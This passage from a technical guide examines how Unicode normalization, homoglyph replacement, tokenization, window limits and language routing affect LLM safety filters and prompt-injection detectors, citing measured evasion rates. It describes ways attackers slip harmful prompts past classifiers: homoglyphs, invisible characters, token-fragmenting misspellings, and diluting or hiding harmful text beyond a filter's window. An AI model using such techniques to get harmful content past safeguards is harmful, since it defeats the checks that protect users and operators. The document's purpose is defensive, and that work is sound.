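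This makes it risky to delete invisible characters only from the filter's copy of a message. If the target model still receives the original, *t(x)* may be harmless while *u(x)* is not. AWS's sample code avoids this problem by cleaning the text before it reaches the model. An operator can also block messages that contain invisible characters, but AWS advises testing that option on ordinary traffic because of possible false positives.

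Homoglyphs can defeat a filter even when it receives exactly the same characters as the target model. A perfect filter would recognize the altered word, but a small classifier trained on ordinary spelling may not, while a much larger target model may still understand it. Replacing homoglyphs with ordinary letters deliberately makes the two spellings identical, which is useful because they mean the same thing. The replacement becomes harmful when it also merges texts with different meanings.

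### Idempotence

An operation *c* is idempotent if running it a second time changes nothing:

*c*(*c*(*x*)) = *c*(*x*).

Applying any of the four Unicode normalization forms a second time doesn't change the text further. A rule that replaces each pair of spaces with a single space, however, can change the text again on a second run. It turns four spaces into two, then two into one.

Idempotence matters because a pipeline may clean the same text more than once. A service might clean a message on arrival, and the target model's tokenizer might then apply the same rule again. If the rule is idempotent, the second run changes nothing. Otherwise, a filter placed between the two runs may check text that the target model never receives.

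AWS warns that deleting invisible characters in one pass can leave new ones behind in some programming languages, depending on how the language stores text. It recommends repeating the deletion until the text stops changing. This repeated deletion is idempotent, and it always finishes because every round that changes the text also shortens it.

Two idempotent steps can form a combination that isn't idempotent. Suppose a filter applies NFC and then deletes invisible characters, and the input has an invisible character between an e and its combining accent. NFC cannot join the e and the accent, and the deletion leaves them adjacent but as separate code points. A second run would join them into é. The skeleton method handles this by applying NFD at both the beginning and the end.

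A replacement table can also need more than one pass. If it changes one character to a second and the second to a third, a single pass stops at the second. The Unicode Consortium resolves these chains in advance so that software needs to apply its look-alike data only once, but production errors before version 7.0 meant that the data was not always idempotent. The blogger paultendo found in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that the look-alike data and NFKC conflict in a few cases, so the order of steps can matter too.

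### Tests on AI-text detectors

Three studies from 2026 measure these effects on AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. These detectors use the same kinds of tokenizer as safety filters, so a clean-up step changes their input in the same way. However, their error rates may not apply to safety filters, because detectors judge style and word statistics while safety filters judge content.

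Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested a detector built on the language model RoBERTa. It caught all the machine-written texts in the test, but missed 41% of them after the researchers added homoglyphs. Applying NFKC before detection left the miss rate at 41%, while replacing common look-alikes with their Latin counterparts reduced it to 2%.

The result agrees with the Unicode documents, which keep normalization and look-alike data separate. Adding NFKC to a filter gives no protection against homoglyphs. The exact percentages deserve less weight because Creanga and Dinu tested only one detector, using only English text, and it wrongly flagged 76.3% of formal human writing at its default threshold. They also did not report how the replacement table affected verdicts on human-written text.

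Their study also tested a second detector, which relied on a program that picks out verbs. With the heaviest use of homoglyphs, this program failed visibly on only 5.2% of texts, but 70% of the verbs it extracted changed. Designing the check to fail closed, which means blocking an input when the check cannot reach a verdict, would have caught few of these errors, because the program usually finished and returned a wrong answer. This result is relevant to any pipeline that extracts information from text before judging it.

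*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) also measures the harm to human writers. Its clean-up deletes zero-width characters, replaces look-alikes using a hand-picked table of 47 pairs, and then applies NFKC. One of the nine detectors scores a text by the probability that a language model assigns to its words. Invisible characters raised its false positive rate on human writing to 98.5%, and the clean-up brought it back to 1.0%. After the clean-up, detection of machine-written text containing homoglyphs recovered to 86–104% of its normal level. On a benchmark that swaps words as well as letters, recovery ranged from 16% to 91%, because no character table can restore a changed word.

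The Consortium's full look-alike list, which has more than 6,000 entries, did worse than the short table, although it removed more of the substituted characters (98.0%, compared with 61.8%). It did not restore detection, and it increased false accusations on unaltered human text for four of the nine detectors, while the short table increased them for none. This is probably because the full list also rewrites ordinary characters, such as the digit 1, and so damages unaltered text. A safety filter that made the equivalent error would block more harmless messages.

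The homoglyph results for trained detectors appear to conflict. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, homoglyph attacks severely weakened detectors based on word probabilities but barely affected trained classifiers. Yet the RoBERTa detector, also a trained classifier, missed 41% of the altered texts. Differences in training data could explain the different results.

### Cleaning the training data

Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for that explanation in *DeBERTa-ConPara*. They trained detectors on either raw or normalized text, then tested each with and without normalization at inference, when a trained model processes new inputs. Repeating the comparison with and without an extra set of handcrafted features gave eight configurations, which they tested on 672,000 texts from RAID, a public benchmark that includes altered copies of its texts and withholds the test labels.

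The table gives the share of machine-written texts that the versions without the extra features caught, at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Training text | Raw text at inference | Normalized text at inference |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Normalized | 79.5% | 94.5% |

Normalizing text at inference improved results, and normalizing the training data worsened them, regardless of whether the other text was normalized. The best results therefore came from training on raw text and normalizing at inference, and the worst came from training on normalized text and testing on raw text. The same combinations were best and worst for the versions with the extra features.

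RAID contains copies of articles that differ from the originals only in a few characters or spaces. Normalization turns these copies back into the originals, and the usual deduplication then discards them. In a sample of 1,892 rows, this removed 35.4%. The harm arose because the detector lost its only examples of altered text, so it could not learn that an altered article and its original belong to the same class.

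Almost all of the difference came from two of the benchmark's twelve kinds of text, those with homoglyphs and those with invisible characters. A detector trained on normalized text and tested on raw text caught 11% of the homoglyph texts and 1% of the invisible-character texts. Training on raw text raised these figures to 86% and 74%. Adding normalization at inference brought both to 97%, the same as for unaltered text.

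The best combination trained the detector on raw text and normalized its inputs at inference, which seems to contradict the usual advice to prepare inputs exactly as in training. Most raw text already resembles its normalized version, so normalizing at inference makes an unusual input look like most of the training data. Without normalization, a detector trained on clean text receives input unlike anything in its training data.

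Small differences in the table mean little because Mady and colleagues trained each configuration only once. When they trained one configuration three times with different random starting points, the results spanned almost 11 percentage points. The 15-point gap in the second row is more convincing, especially since it agrees with the results by type of alteration. On two English collections without such alterations, normalization at inference changed almost nothing, with detection rates matching to four decimal places. The study covers no other languages.

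The practical lesson for a safety filter would be to keep altered examples in the training set and clean the text when the filter runs. Nobody has repeated the eight-way comparison on a safety filter, but the harm comes from duplicates vanishing from the training set, which does not depend on the detector's task. The warning about training data therefore probably applies to safety filters better than the percentages do.

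### A Polish safety filter

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe a safety filter of the same name, a 124-million-parameter classifier they trained to flag Polish text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They then added a clean-up step that requires no further training. It replaces Greek and Cyrillic look-alikes, repairs unusual spacing, shortens runs of repeated characters and turns digits used as letters back into letters.

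The Unicode normalization step was tested on 520 harmful prompts, each altered in six ways, by counting how many of the filter's verdicts differed from those on the original prompts.

| Alteration | Changed verdicts without clean-up | Changed verdicts with clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0% |
| Digits used as letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Added spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated characters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
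| Missing Polish accents | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several alterations together | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Look-alike letters were among the milder alterations, and the clean-up completely neutralized them. Spaces and repeated characters did more damage, and the Unicode normalization forms have no rule for removing either. The researchers did not restore missing accents, because software cannot reliably tell where they belonged and the filter already worked well without them.

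A changed verdict does not necessarily mean a successful attack, because the filter gives a separate verdict for each of five categories and a prompt can lose one flag but keep another. But the filter's overall quality changed in a similar way. Górski and colleagues measure it with the macro F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, is averaged over the five categories and equals 1 for a perfect filter. The alterations lowered it from 0.496 to an average of 0.405, and the clean-up raised it to 0.473.

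Górski and colleagues call their test a "partly closed loop". They created the alterations themselves, wrote a step to reverse them and had already used three of the six to train the filter. They did not test an adaptive attacker, who would look for changes that the step does not cover. More than half of the changed verdicts remained when alterations were combined, which gives some idea of the difficulty.

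The test also could not measure false positives caused by the clean-up, because all 520 prompts were harmful. Baszta was already too strict. At the same thresholds, it flagged 35.7% of the harmless texts in a public Polish benchmark, and the effect of the clean-up on that figure is unknown.

### Filters on the market

Hackett, Birch and colleagues found in *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) that altered text could defeat six prominent detectors of malicious prompts, including products from Microsoft and Meta, with success rates of up to 100%.

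Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* tells developers to migrate to Llama Prompt Guard 2. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the new version has a modified tokenizer that resists attempts to disguise words by breaking them up. Because the change is in the filter's tokenizer, it protects the filter without altering the text that the target model receives.

It is unclear how much the new tokenizer helps. In Meta's own test, the new version detected 97.5% of English attacks at a 1% false positive rate, up from 21.2% for the old version. But Meta attributes this gain to a new training method and gives no separate result for altered characters. It also lists adaptive attacks among the remaining weaknesses. To find out whether the fix works, an operator would have to compare the two versions on the same altered texts.

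### The cost of aggressive clean-up

The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD must not be "blindly applied" to arbitrary text. It compares them to converting text to capitals, which can help when matching words but changes the text. NFKC turns "1¼ cups of flour" into what reads as 11/4 cups, more than twice as much. It also turns 2⁵ into 25, so a mathematics tutor that receives the normalized text will answer the wrong question. Such errors rarely matter when only the filter reads the normalized copy, since neither version of the recipe is harmful, but the user gets a worse answer if the target model reads it too.

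Removing accents damages names most. No normalization form includes this step, but developers often add it, as Mady and colleagues do in their clean-up. "José" becomes "Jose", and the Polish city of Łódź becomes "Łodz", which keeps its Ł because Unicode does not treat the stroke as a separate accent. The target model would then misspell the name in a letter or certificate.

Hindi and Thai write several vowels as combining marks, so a step that deletes all such marks also deletes those vowels, which does more damage than misspelling names. Meta evaluated its detector in both languages, but an operator who put an accent-stripping step designed for English in front of it would feed it damaged Hindi and Thai text.

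Invisible characters also have legitimate uses. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" when an invisible character keeps two of its letters from joining, and "names of" when that character is removed. The Malayalam word for eyewitness is misspelled without the same character, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs a related one to display properly. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales also depend on hidden characters, and if these are deleted, as AWS recommends, a model may receive a plain black flag. AWS considers this a minor drawback for most businesses, which is reasonable for flags but would not be for Persian.

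Replacing look-alike characters can corrupt ordinary text in other languages. Several of the most common Russian letters look like Latin ones, so a table that always converts to Latin would turn an ordinary Russian sentence into a mixture of two alphabets. A filter trained on Russian would then have to process mixed-alphabet words, the same problem the table was meant to solve in English.

Program code mostly survives the four normalization forms because it is largely ASCII. The additional steps are more dangerous. Merging repeated spaces destroys the indentation that defines a Python program's structure, and replacing the digit 1 with the letter l would break both code and account numbers. The clean-up of Górski and colleagues avoids some of this damage by exempting web addresses, email addresses and numbers.

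More selective rules can reduce the damage to legitimate text. The Unicode Consortium recommends allowing invisible joining characters only in the contexts where a language needs them, and expects the check to add little overhead because these characters are rare. It also defines a test for text that mixes scripts. An operator could replace look-alikes only in words that combine scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic, which would leave ordinary Russian and Greek text unchanged. The test misses some look-alike words, and a few legitimate brand names mix scripts. The Consortium wrote both rules for names and addresses, so a service that applies them to whole messages has to measure the false positive rate separately in each language it supports.

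## Tokenization and length limits

After normalization, the tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The split depends on exact spelling, so one typing error can change several tokens. Length limits are also in tokens, and small filters have much lower limits than the target model. Either effect can leave a filter with less usable information than the target model has.

### How three algorithms split a word

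Most current tokenizers use the byte-pair encoding, WordPiece or Unigram algorithm. Byte-pair encoding began as a compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it for translation systems, whose vocabularies were typically limited to 30,000–50,000 whole words. Training starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so identical text always produces identical tokens, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out.

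A miniature corpus from Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization* is small enough to work through by hand. It contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The first three merges are:

| Merge | Occurrences of the pair | Effect on "hugs" |
|---|---|---|
| u + g → ug | 20 | h, ug, s |
| u + n → un | 16 | no change |
| h + ug → hug | 15 | hug, s |

If training stops here, the vocabulary has ten pieces: the seven letters in the corpus plus "ug", "un" and "hug". The word "hugs" becomes two tokens, "hug" and "s".

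Unigram training works in the opposite direction. According to *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of tokenization, it starts with far more pieces than the final vocabulary will hold and repeatedly removes the least probable ones. *Subword Regularization* (2018), which introduced the method, treats the pieces as independent. The probability of a split into pieces *x*₁ to *xₘ* is therefore the product

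*P* = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂) × … × *p*(*xₘ*),

and the tokenizer chooses the split with the highest product. Suppose a Unigram tokenizer has the same ten pieces, with probabilities proportional to how often each string occurs in the corpus. (Real training estimates them in repeated rounds, so they would differ somewhat.) The ten counts add up to 164.

| Split of "hugs" | Calculation | Probability |
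|---|---|---|
| hug, s | 15/164 × 5/164 | 0.0028 |
| h, ug, s | 15/164 × 20/164 × 5/164 | 0.00034 |
| h, u, g, s | 15/164 × 36/164 × 20/164 × 5/164 | 0.000075 |

Unigram also splits "hugs" into "hug" and "s". Splits with fewer pieces tend to have higher probabilities because each extra piece multiplies the probability by another number below 1.

WordPiece builds its vocabulary by merging, like byte-pair encoding, but chooses the merges that make the training text most probable. To split a word, it takes the longest piece that matches the beginning, then repeats this with the remainder (Song, Salcianu et al., 2020, *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*). If a vocabulary contains "no", "now", "here" and "where" but not "nowhere", WordPiece splits "nowhere" into "now" and "here", because "now" is the longest match. Unigram chooses "no" and "where" if the product of their probabilities is higher than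 that of "now" and "here". With byte-pair encoding, the split depends on which merges were learned first.

The algorithms also treat unfamiliar characters differently. According to Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization*, WordPiece replaces a whole word with a single "unknown" token if it cannot match one part of it, whereas byte-pair encoding marks only the unfamiliar character as unknown. Every unknown word becomes the same token, so a filter has to judge it from context. Some tokenizers avoid this problem by including all 256 byte values in their vocabulary, which lets them represent any character.

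### How a typing error changes the tokens

If someone types "husg" instead of "hugs", none of the three merges applies, and byte-pair encoding outputs h, u, s, g. Swapping two letters doubles the number of tokens and removes "hug", the token that carried the meaning. Unigram outputs the same four letters because no multi-letter piece fits. A model then has to infer the word from letters that occur in thousands of other words.

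Byte-pair encoding has another weakness with misspelled text. Its vocabulary keeps intermediate pieces that were created while building longer tokens. If nearly every "ug" in a corpus is merged into "hug", "ug" stays in the vocabulary but rarely appears as a separate token in ordinary text, so the model learns little about it. A misspelling can cause the tokenizer to use such pieces. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed them from existing tokenizers, which reduced fragmentation and made models more robust to misspelled input without harming overall performance, often with no further training.

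In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of tokenizer matters by training 14 language models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. They then asked the models easy questions in original and altered versions. Native speakers wrote the alterations to resemble everyday errors. Typing errors, missing spaces and similar noise lowered accuracy by an average of 15% in English and 21% in the other four languages, relative to the original questions.

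One of their Turkish examples also shows how two tokenizers can split the same text differently. When the space in "gün sayısı" ("number of days") is missing, the tokenizer of mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, produces gün, s, ay and ısı, while Llama 3.2's produces gü, ns, ay and ısı. Only mBERT's tokenizer keeps gün, the word for "day", intact. Both outputs also contain ay and ısı, which happen to be the Turkish words for "moon" and "heat". A filter with one tokenizer and a target model with the other would therefore receive different tokens from the same characters. Tokenizers can also differ on numbers, since some split them into groups of three digits and others into single digits.

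*Broken Tokens?* finds that language models cope well with unusual splits of correctly spelled text, so different tokens do not have to lead to different interpretations. Misspelled text is harder, and model size may matter more there. Altıntaş and colleagues compared versions of one model with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and found similar robustness to most alterations, with noise an exception. If larger models handle noise better, small filters are at a disadvantage with misspellings, as they may be with homoglyphs.

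Fragmentation can also help detect disguised text. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes counting characters per token, because disguised text splits into many more and shorter tokens than normal writing. In the miniature example, "hugs" has two characters per token and "husg" has one. The check adds almost no computation because the tokenizer has to run anyway.

### Is Unigram a sufficient remedy?

*TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025), from the security firm HiddenLayer, found that altered text could mislead classifiers that used byte-pair encoding or WordPiece, but not those that used Unigram. However, the history of Meta's Prompt Guard suggests that choosing a filter with a Unigram tokenizer does not solve the problem.

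The first version already had such a tokenizer. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* lists its base model as mDeBERTa-v3-base, a multilingual model from Microsoft. According to Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v2*, this model family uses a tokenizer based on SentencePiece, a software package that treats spaces as ordinary characters. SentencePiece supports both byte-pair encoding and Unigram, but Hugging Face's code describes this tokenizer as based on Unigram.

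Version 2 kept the base model, yet Meta modified its tokenizer, so the company evidently did not consider the standard Unigram tokenizer sufficient.

Unigram also showed no general advantage in *TokSuite*. The only Unigram tokenizer tested, from the multilingual model XGLM, lost 12% of its accuracy on noisy English. The byte-pair tokenizers lost between 11% and 19%, and mBERT's WordPiece tokenizer lost 18%. On noise in other languages, XGLM lost 22%, slightly worse than average. It did far better than the rest on decorative Unicode characters, but Altıntaş and colleagues attribute that to NFKC normalization. The most robust tokenizer overall, TokenMonster, uses none of the three standard algorithms. It limits how many ways the same word can be split, for example by not creating separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space. These comparisons are only suggestive for filters,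 because the models answered questions instead of classifying text, and the tokenizers differed in vocabulary as well as algorithm.

Meta's results do not isolate the effect of the modified tokenizer. The company attributes version 2's much higher recall (the share of attacks detected) to a new training objective that penalizes overconfident predictions on harmless prompts. It also expanded the training data.

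Meta's AUC figures support that explanation. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, rose only from 0.987 to 0.998, so version 1 already ranked most attacks above most harmless prompts. Its low recall, 21.2% at a false positive rate of 1%, probably came from a small number of harmless prompts with very high scores, which forced the threshold up. Penalizing such scores addresses this directly, while a tokenizer that handles disguised attacks better would not obviously do so.

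Results from outside tests vary too much to isolate any effect of the tokenizer. Mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard* reports that version 2 caught 97.3% of the attacks in one collection. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports 13.6% recall at the default threshold on a different kind of attack. The AUC in that test was 0.93, so a lower threshold would have caught many more attacks.

*WebAgentGuard* (2026) measured recall of 33.1% for version 1 and 2.1% for version 2 on attacks against AI agents that browse the web. The drop is consistent with a change in scope. Meta removed a category for prompts that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, and version 2 flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. The broader scope of version 1 also led to false positives. In a test on documents retrieved for an AI assistant, *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small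 Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) found that version 1 caught 90% of attacks but flagged 69% of harmless texts.

Even a direct comparison of the two versions on misspelled attacks would mix the effects of the tokenizer, the data and the objective. To separate them, Meta would have to retrain version 2 with the old tokenizer. Until someone publishes such a test, Unigram is best regarded as protection against some alterations, and an operator still has to check that protection on their own filter. The tokenizer's effect matters in practice because Chennabasappa and Nikolaidis report that Meta uses LlamaFirewall, a security toolkit that includes Prompt Guard 2, in its own production systems.

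### Texts longer than the filter's window

Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words of English. A target model with a context window of 128,000 tokens can accept 250 times as much. Meta advises developers to split longer prompts into segments and scan them in parallel. How developers split the text and combine the scores determines what the filter can miss.

Truncation is the simplest and weakest way to handle long inputs. If the filter reads only the first 512 tokens, all texts that share those tokens receive the same score, whatever follows. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, examined a filter that includes a small text encoder with a 256-token limit. In one test, the filter had to check an answer against a source passage. The passage came before the question and answer, so truncation removed both of them from every input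 longer than 1,000 tokens.

In a second test, on harmful prompts, truncation did little to impair detection. The encoder reached an AUC of about 0.79 on prompts longer than 1,000 tokens, although it read only the beginning of each. The harmful subject ran throughout these prompts, so the first, middle and last parts were almost equally informative. Such a benchmark makes truncation look safer than it is, because an attacker can choose where to put the harmful part.

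Splitting the text into separate segments covers all of it, but a boundary can divide a sentence between two segments. Overlapping windows reduce this problem. If each window holds *W* tokens and shares *O* of them with the next, any passage of up to *O* + 1 tokens fits inside at least one window. The table applies this to a 10,000-token document and a 512-token filter. Its last column assumes that the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows, that errors in different windows are independent, and that one flagged window blocks the document.

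| Method | Windows | Longest passage certain to fit in one window | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 1 | none after token 512 | 1% |
| Separate segments | 20 | 1 token | 18% |
| Overlap of 64 tokens | 23 | 65 tokens | 21% |
| Overlap of 256 tokens | 39 | 257 tokens | 32% |

Overlapping a filter's windows by any practical amount doesn't help when the meaning depends on passages that are far apart. Suppose a dinner party plan mentions a guest's nut allergy on the first page and lists ground almonds in the dessert on the ninth. Each page is harmless alone, and a reader would have to see both to notice the danger. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Overflow*, found that harmful requests can get through, even with overlapping windows, when the filter's window is much shorter than the target model's context.

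The usual way to combine the results is to take the highest score of any window. This method finds a single alarming passage wherever it occurs, but misses weak evidence spread across several windows. If three windows score 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, the document passes. Averaging all the scores instead can hide a single alarming passage. For example, one window with a score of 0.9 among nineteen with 0.05 produces an average of 0.09.

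Ronchetti instead averaged the two highest scores, which makes the result less sensitive to one erratic window. On long harmful prompts, the AUC was 0.828, compared with 0.815 for the highest score alone, but this gain is smaller than the statistical uncertainty. Averaging would also let the example document with one alarming window pass, because its two highest scores average 0.475.

Taking the highest score also produces more false alarms as documents get longer. The rate grows more slowly than in the table because windows from one document resemble each other, so their errors are not independent. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured the false positive rate of six larger filters that read segments of 512 words. It was 14% for a single segment and 35% for 64 segments. With segments of 64 words, it reached 75% on the longest texts. Rates on ordinary documents may be higher, since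 the study excluded any filler text that a filter flagged as unsafe. An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the score needed to flag a window, but the filter then misses more attacks.

### Filters that read longer texts

*LongGuard* shows that a filter with a long context window can read a long text without splitting it and still judge it unreliably. Chen and colleagues placed short harmful and harmless samples in neutral Wikipedia text and gave the result to 15 filters, counting different settings of the same model separately. The total length ranged from 256 to 32,768 words. The table shows the share of harmful samples that five of the filters caught.

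| Filter | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, 20 billion parameters | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion | 92% | 87% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 66% | 26% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 56% | 9% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 41% | 7% | 0% |

Averaged over all 15 filters, recall fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest. When the researchers filled the whole text with copies of the harmful sample as a control, recall fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, the shrinking share of harmful text, rather than from length itself. Consistent with this, measurements inside six of the filters showed that as the text grew, the share of attention (the weights a model uses to combine information from different tokens) on the harmful sample dropped to between a third and a fifth of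 its original value.

In prompts of 16,384 words, recall was also 31 percentage points lower for samples in the middle than for those at either end. Some filters stopped producing usable verdicts. At the longest length, the software could not interpret 40% of the outputs from one filter, WildGuard. An operator has to decide in advance whether to let the input through in such cases (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

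These texts were artificial, and a harmful sample placed among unrelated encyclopedia articles may be harder to find than harmful content in a typical long prompt. In Ronchetti's prompts, for example, the harmful subject was present throughout. But an attacker can add harmless text, so the artificial texts may resemble a deliberate attack more closely than ordinary long prompts do.

Chen and colleagues tested two remedies that require no retraining. The first runs the filter on the whole text and, if it finds nothing, again on short segments. Across six filters, this raised the average F1 score for harmful content from 0.65 to 0.82, but it also raised the false positive rate from 17% to 29%. The second, which requires access to the filter's internals, strengthens the parts of the filter's attention that respond most to harmful passages. It raised the F1 score to 0.76 and the false positive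 rate to 22%. Filters that already handled long texts well gained almost nothing from either method.

Ronchetti tested an approach that avoids isolating the segments. One part of the study's filter, kNNGuard, compares a language model's internal activations with those from 50 allowed and 50 forbidden example prompts. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at any token reflect everything before it. Reading them at every 256th token produces a series of scores from one run, each covering all the preceding text. On long harmful prompts, the AUC of this part rose from 0.554, barely better than chance, to 0.722 when the examples were also long, and to 0.828 with the additional readings. The additional readings did not help with the test that checked answers against a source passage, because the answer came last and the earlier readings all preceded it.

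### What it costs to read everything

Splitting a long text into segments takes less computation than processing it whole. Each attention layer compares about 100 million pairs of tokens when a model reads 10,000 tokens together, but about 5 million when it reads them as twenty segments of 512. Model size matters even more, because the rest of the computation grows with the number of parameters. A filter with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 90 times as much computation per token as one with 86 million.

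Meta reports that the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 takes 92.4 milliseconds to scan 512 tokens on a data-centre graphics processor. Scanning twenty segments one after another would take 1.8 seconds, although scanning them in parallel would be faster. The smaller version takes 19.3 milliseconds per segment, or 0.4 seconds for all twenty, but it has lower recall (88.7% instead of 97.5% in Meta's English test) and is weaker in other languages. Groq, which hosts the larger version, charges $0.04 per million tokens, so scanning the whole document would cost about $0.0004. For most services, the added false alarms will be a bigger problem than the cost.

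Larger filters vary widely in speed. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports median delays of 20 milliseconds for a Llama Guard model with 1 billion parameters, 63 for one with 8 billion and 86 for one with 12 billion. An Nvidia filter, also with 8 billion parameters, took 243 milliseconds. These figures and Meta's come from separate tests, so comparisons are meaningful only within each set.

The segment method of Chen and colleagues processed 1.4 times as many tokens as a single reading for 256-word inputs and 2.9 times as many for 32,768-word inputs. Strengthening attention required at most 1.8 times as much processing as a single reading. An operator who scans with a small filter first could reserve these methods for long inputs, where they help most.

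### Languages that use up the limit sooner

A 512-token limit holds less text in some languages than in others. For *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) translated 120 short programming lessons from English into five languages and counted the tokens with three tokenizers. The Bengali text took 1.56 times as many tokens as the English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, and about 4.5 times as many with the Qwen2.5 and Mistral tokenizers.

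Dividing a token limit by this ratio gives the amount of equivalent English text that fits. Roy and colleagues did this for a window of 128,000 tokens. The table gives the results for a limit of 512 tokens.

| Language | GPT-4o tokenizer | Qwen2.5 tokenizer | Mistral tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| Arabic | 356 | 301 | 133 |
| Bengali | 328 | 114 | 115 |
| Hindi | 298 | 105 | 98 |
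| Tamil | 245 | 78 | 78 |
| Yoruba | 216 | 161 | 154 |

The figures show how large the effect can be, but Prompt Guard's tokenizer was not among the three tested. It has a multilingual vocabulary of about 251,000 tokens, so it is probably closer to GPT-4o's tokenizer than to the other two. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* gives the full size of the "86M" model as 278.8 million parameters, so the vocabulary accounts for more than two thirds of the total.

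The lessons kept programming terms in English, so ordinary prose may need even more tokens. For Bengali items written mostly in Bengali script, the GPT-4o ratio rose to between 1.8 and 2.1. Humans fully reviewed only the Bengali and Hindi translations, so the other rows are less certain. Yoruba has the highest GPT-4o ratio despite using the Latin alphabet, so an operator cannot predict a high ratio from the script alone.

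A filter that truncates its input checks less of a Tamil message than of its English equivalent. Splitting the input into segments lets the filter check the whole message, but the Tamil version needs more segments, and each one can raise a false alarm. At GPT-4o's ratio, the Tamil version of a 10,000-token English document fills 41 segments instead of 20. Under the assumptions used earlier, this raises the chance of a false alarm from 18% to 34%, even if the filter is equally accurate in both languages. The warning sign proposed in *Broken-Token* has a similar weakness, because a threshold set on English could flag ordinary text in any language that splits into short tokens.

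Better tokenizers can narrow these gaps. Arnett (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, reports on about 7,000 monolingual tokenizers for 97 languages. Differences between languages persisted even when training data and vocabulary size were equal. Choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language reduced them significantly, as did allowing tokens to extend across spaces.

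*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) proposes giving existing models single tokens for characters that currently take several. In tests on 12 languages, a small Llama model often reached similar internal states with the shorter input. This is encouraging, but a filter with extra tokens would still need new tests of its recall and false positive rate.

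Operators who cannot change the tokenizer can at least measure segments with the filter's tokenizer. Segments with a fixed number of words may stay under a 512-token limit in English but exceed it in Tamil. If the filter truncates the segments that are too long, it leaves unchecked gaps throughout the document, even though the logs record every segment as scanned.

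## Language identification and routing

The language of a message affects its length in tokens. In many pipelines, it also determines which safety filter checks the message, or whether the service accepts it at all. A program called the identifier guesses the language, and its guess can be wrong.

A harmful message in Somali, for example, can get through for three reasons. The language identifier may mislabel it and route it to a filter that cannot process Somali. A translator in front of the filter may lose the harmful meaning. Or the filter may perform poorly in Somali even when the label is correct. A log that records only the verdict does not distinguish these cases, but an operator can do so by repeating the test with the correct label entered by hand, and then with a human translation. The distinction matters because a better identifier fixes only mislabelling.

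### From character sequences to language scores

Many current identifiers use fastText, an open-source text classifier. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLID-v3*, describe how it works. The program breaks a text into words and short character sequences. The word "night", for instance, contains the three-character sequences "nig", "igh" and "ght". In training, fastText learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each word and sequence. To label a new text, it combines the vectors of everything in the text into a single vector *v* and computes one score for each language ℓ:

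*z*(ℓ) = *w*(ℓ) · *v*,

where *w*(ℓ) is a list of weights learned for that language. A sequence such as "ght", which is common in English and rare in French, raises the English score. A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

*p*(ℓ) = exp *z*(ℓ) / Σ exp *z*(*k*),

where the sum runs over every language *k* on the identifier's list. The table shows two sentences with invented scores, for an identifier that knows only three languages in each case.

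| Sentence | Scores | Shares | Label at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English 2.0, Dutch 1.0, German 0.0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | English |
| Bosnian | Bosnian 1.2, Croatian 1.1, Serbian 1.0 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | none |

A confidence threshold withholds the label when the highest share is too low. Raising the threshold produces fewer wrong labels but leaves more texts unlabeled, so the pipeline needs a rule for handling unlabeled texts.

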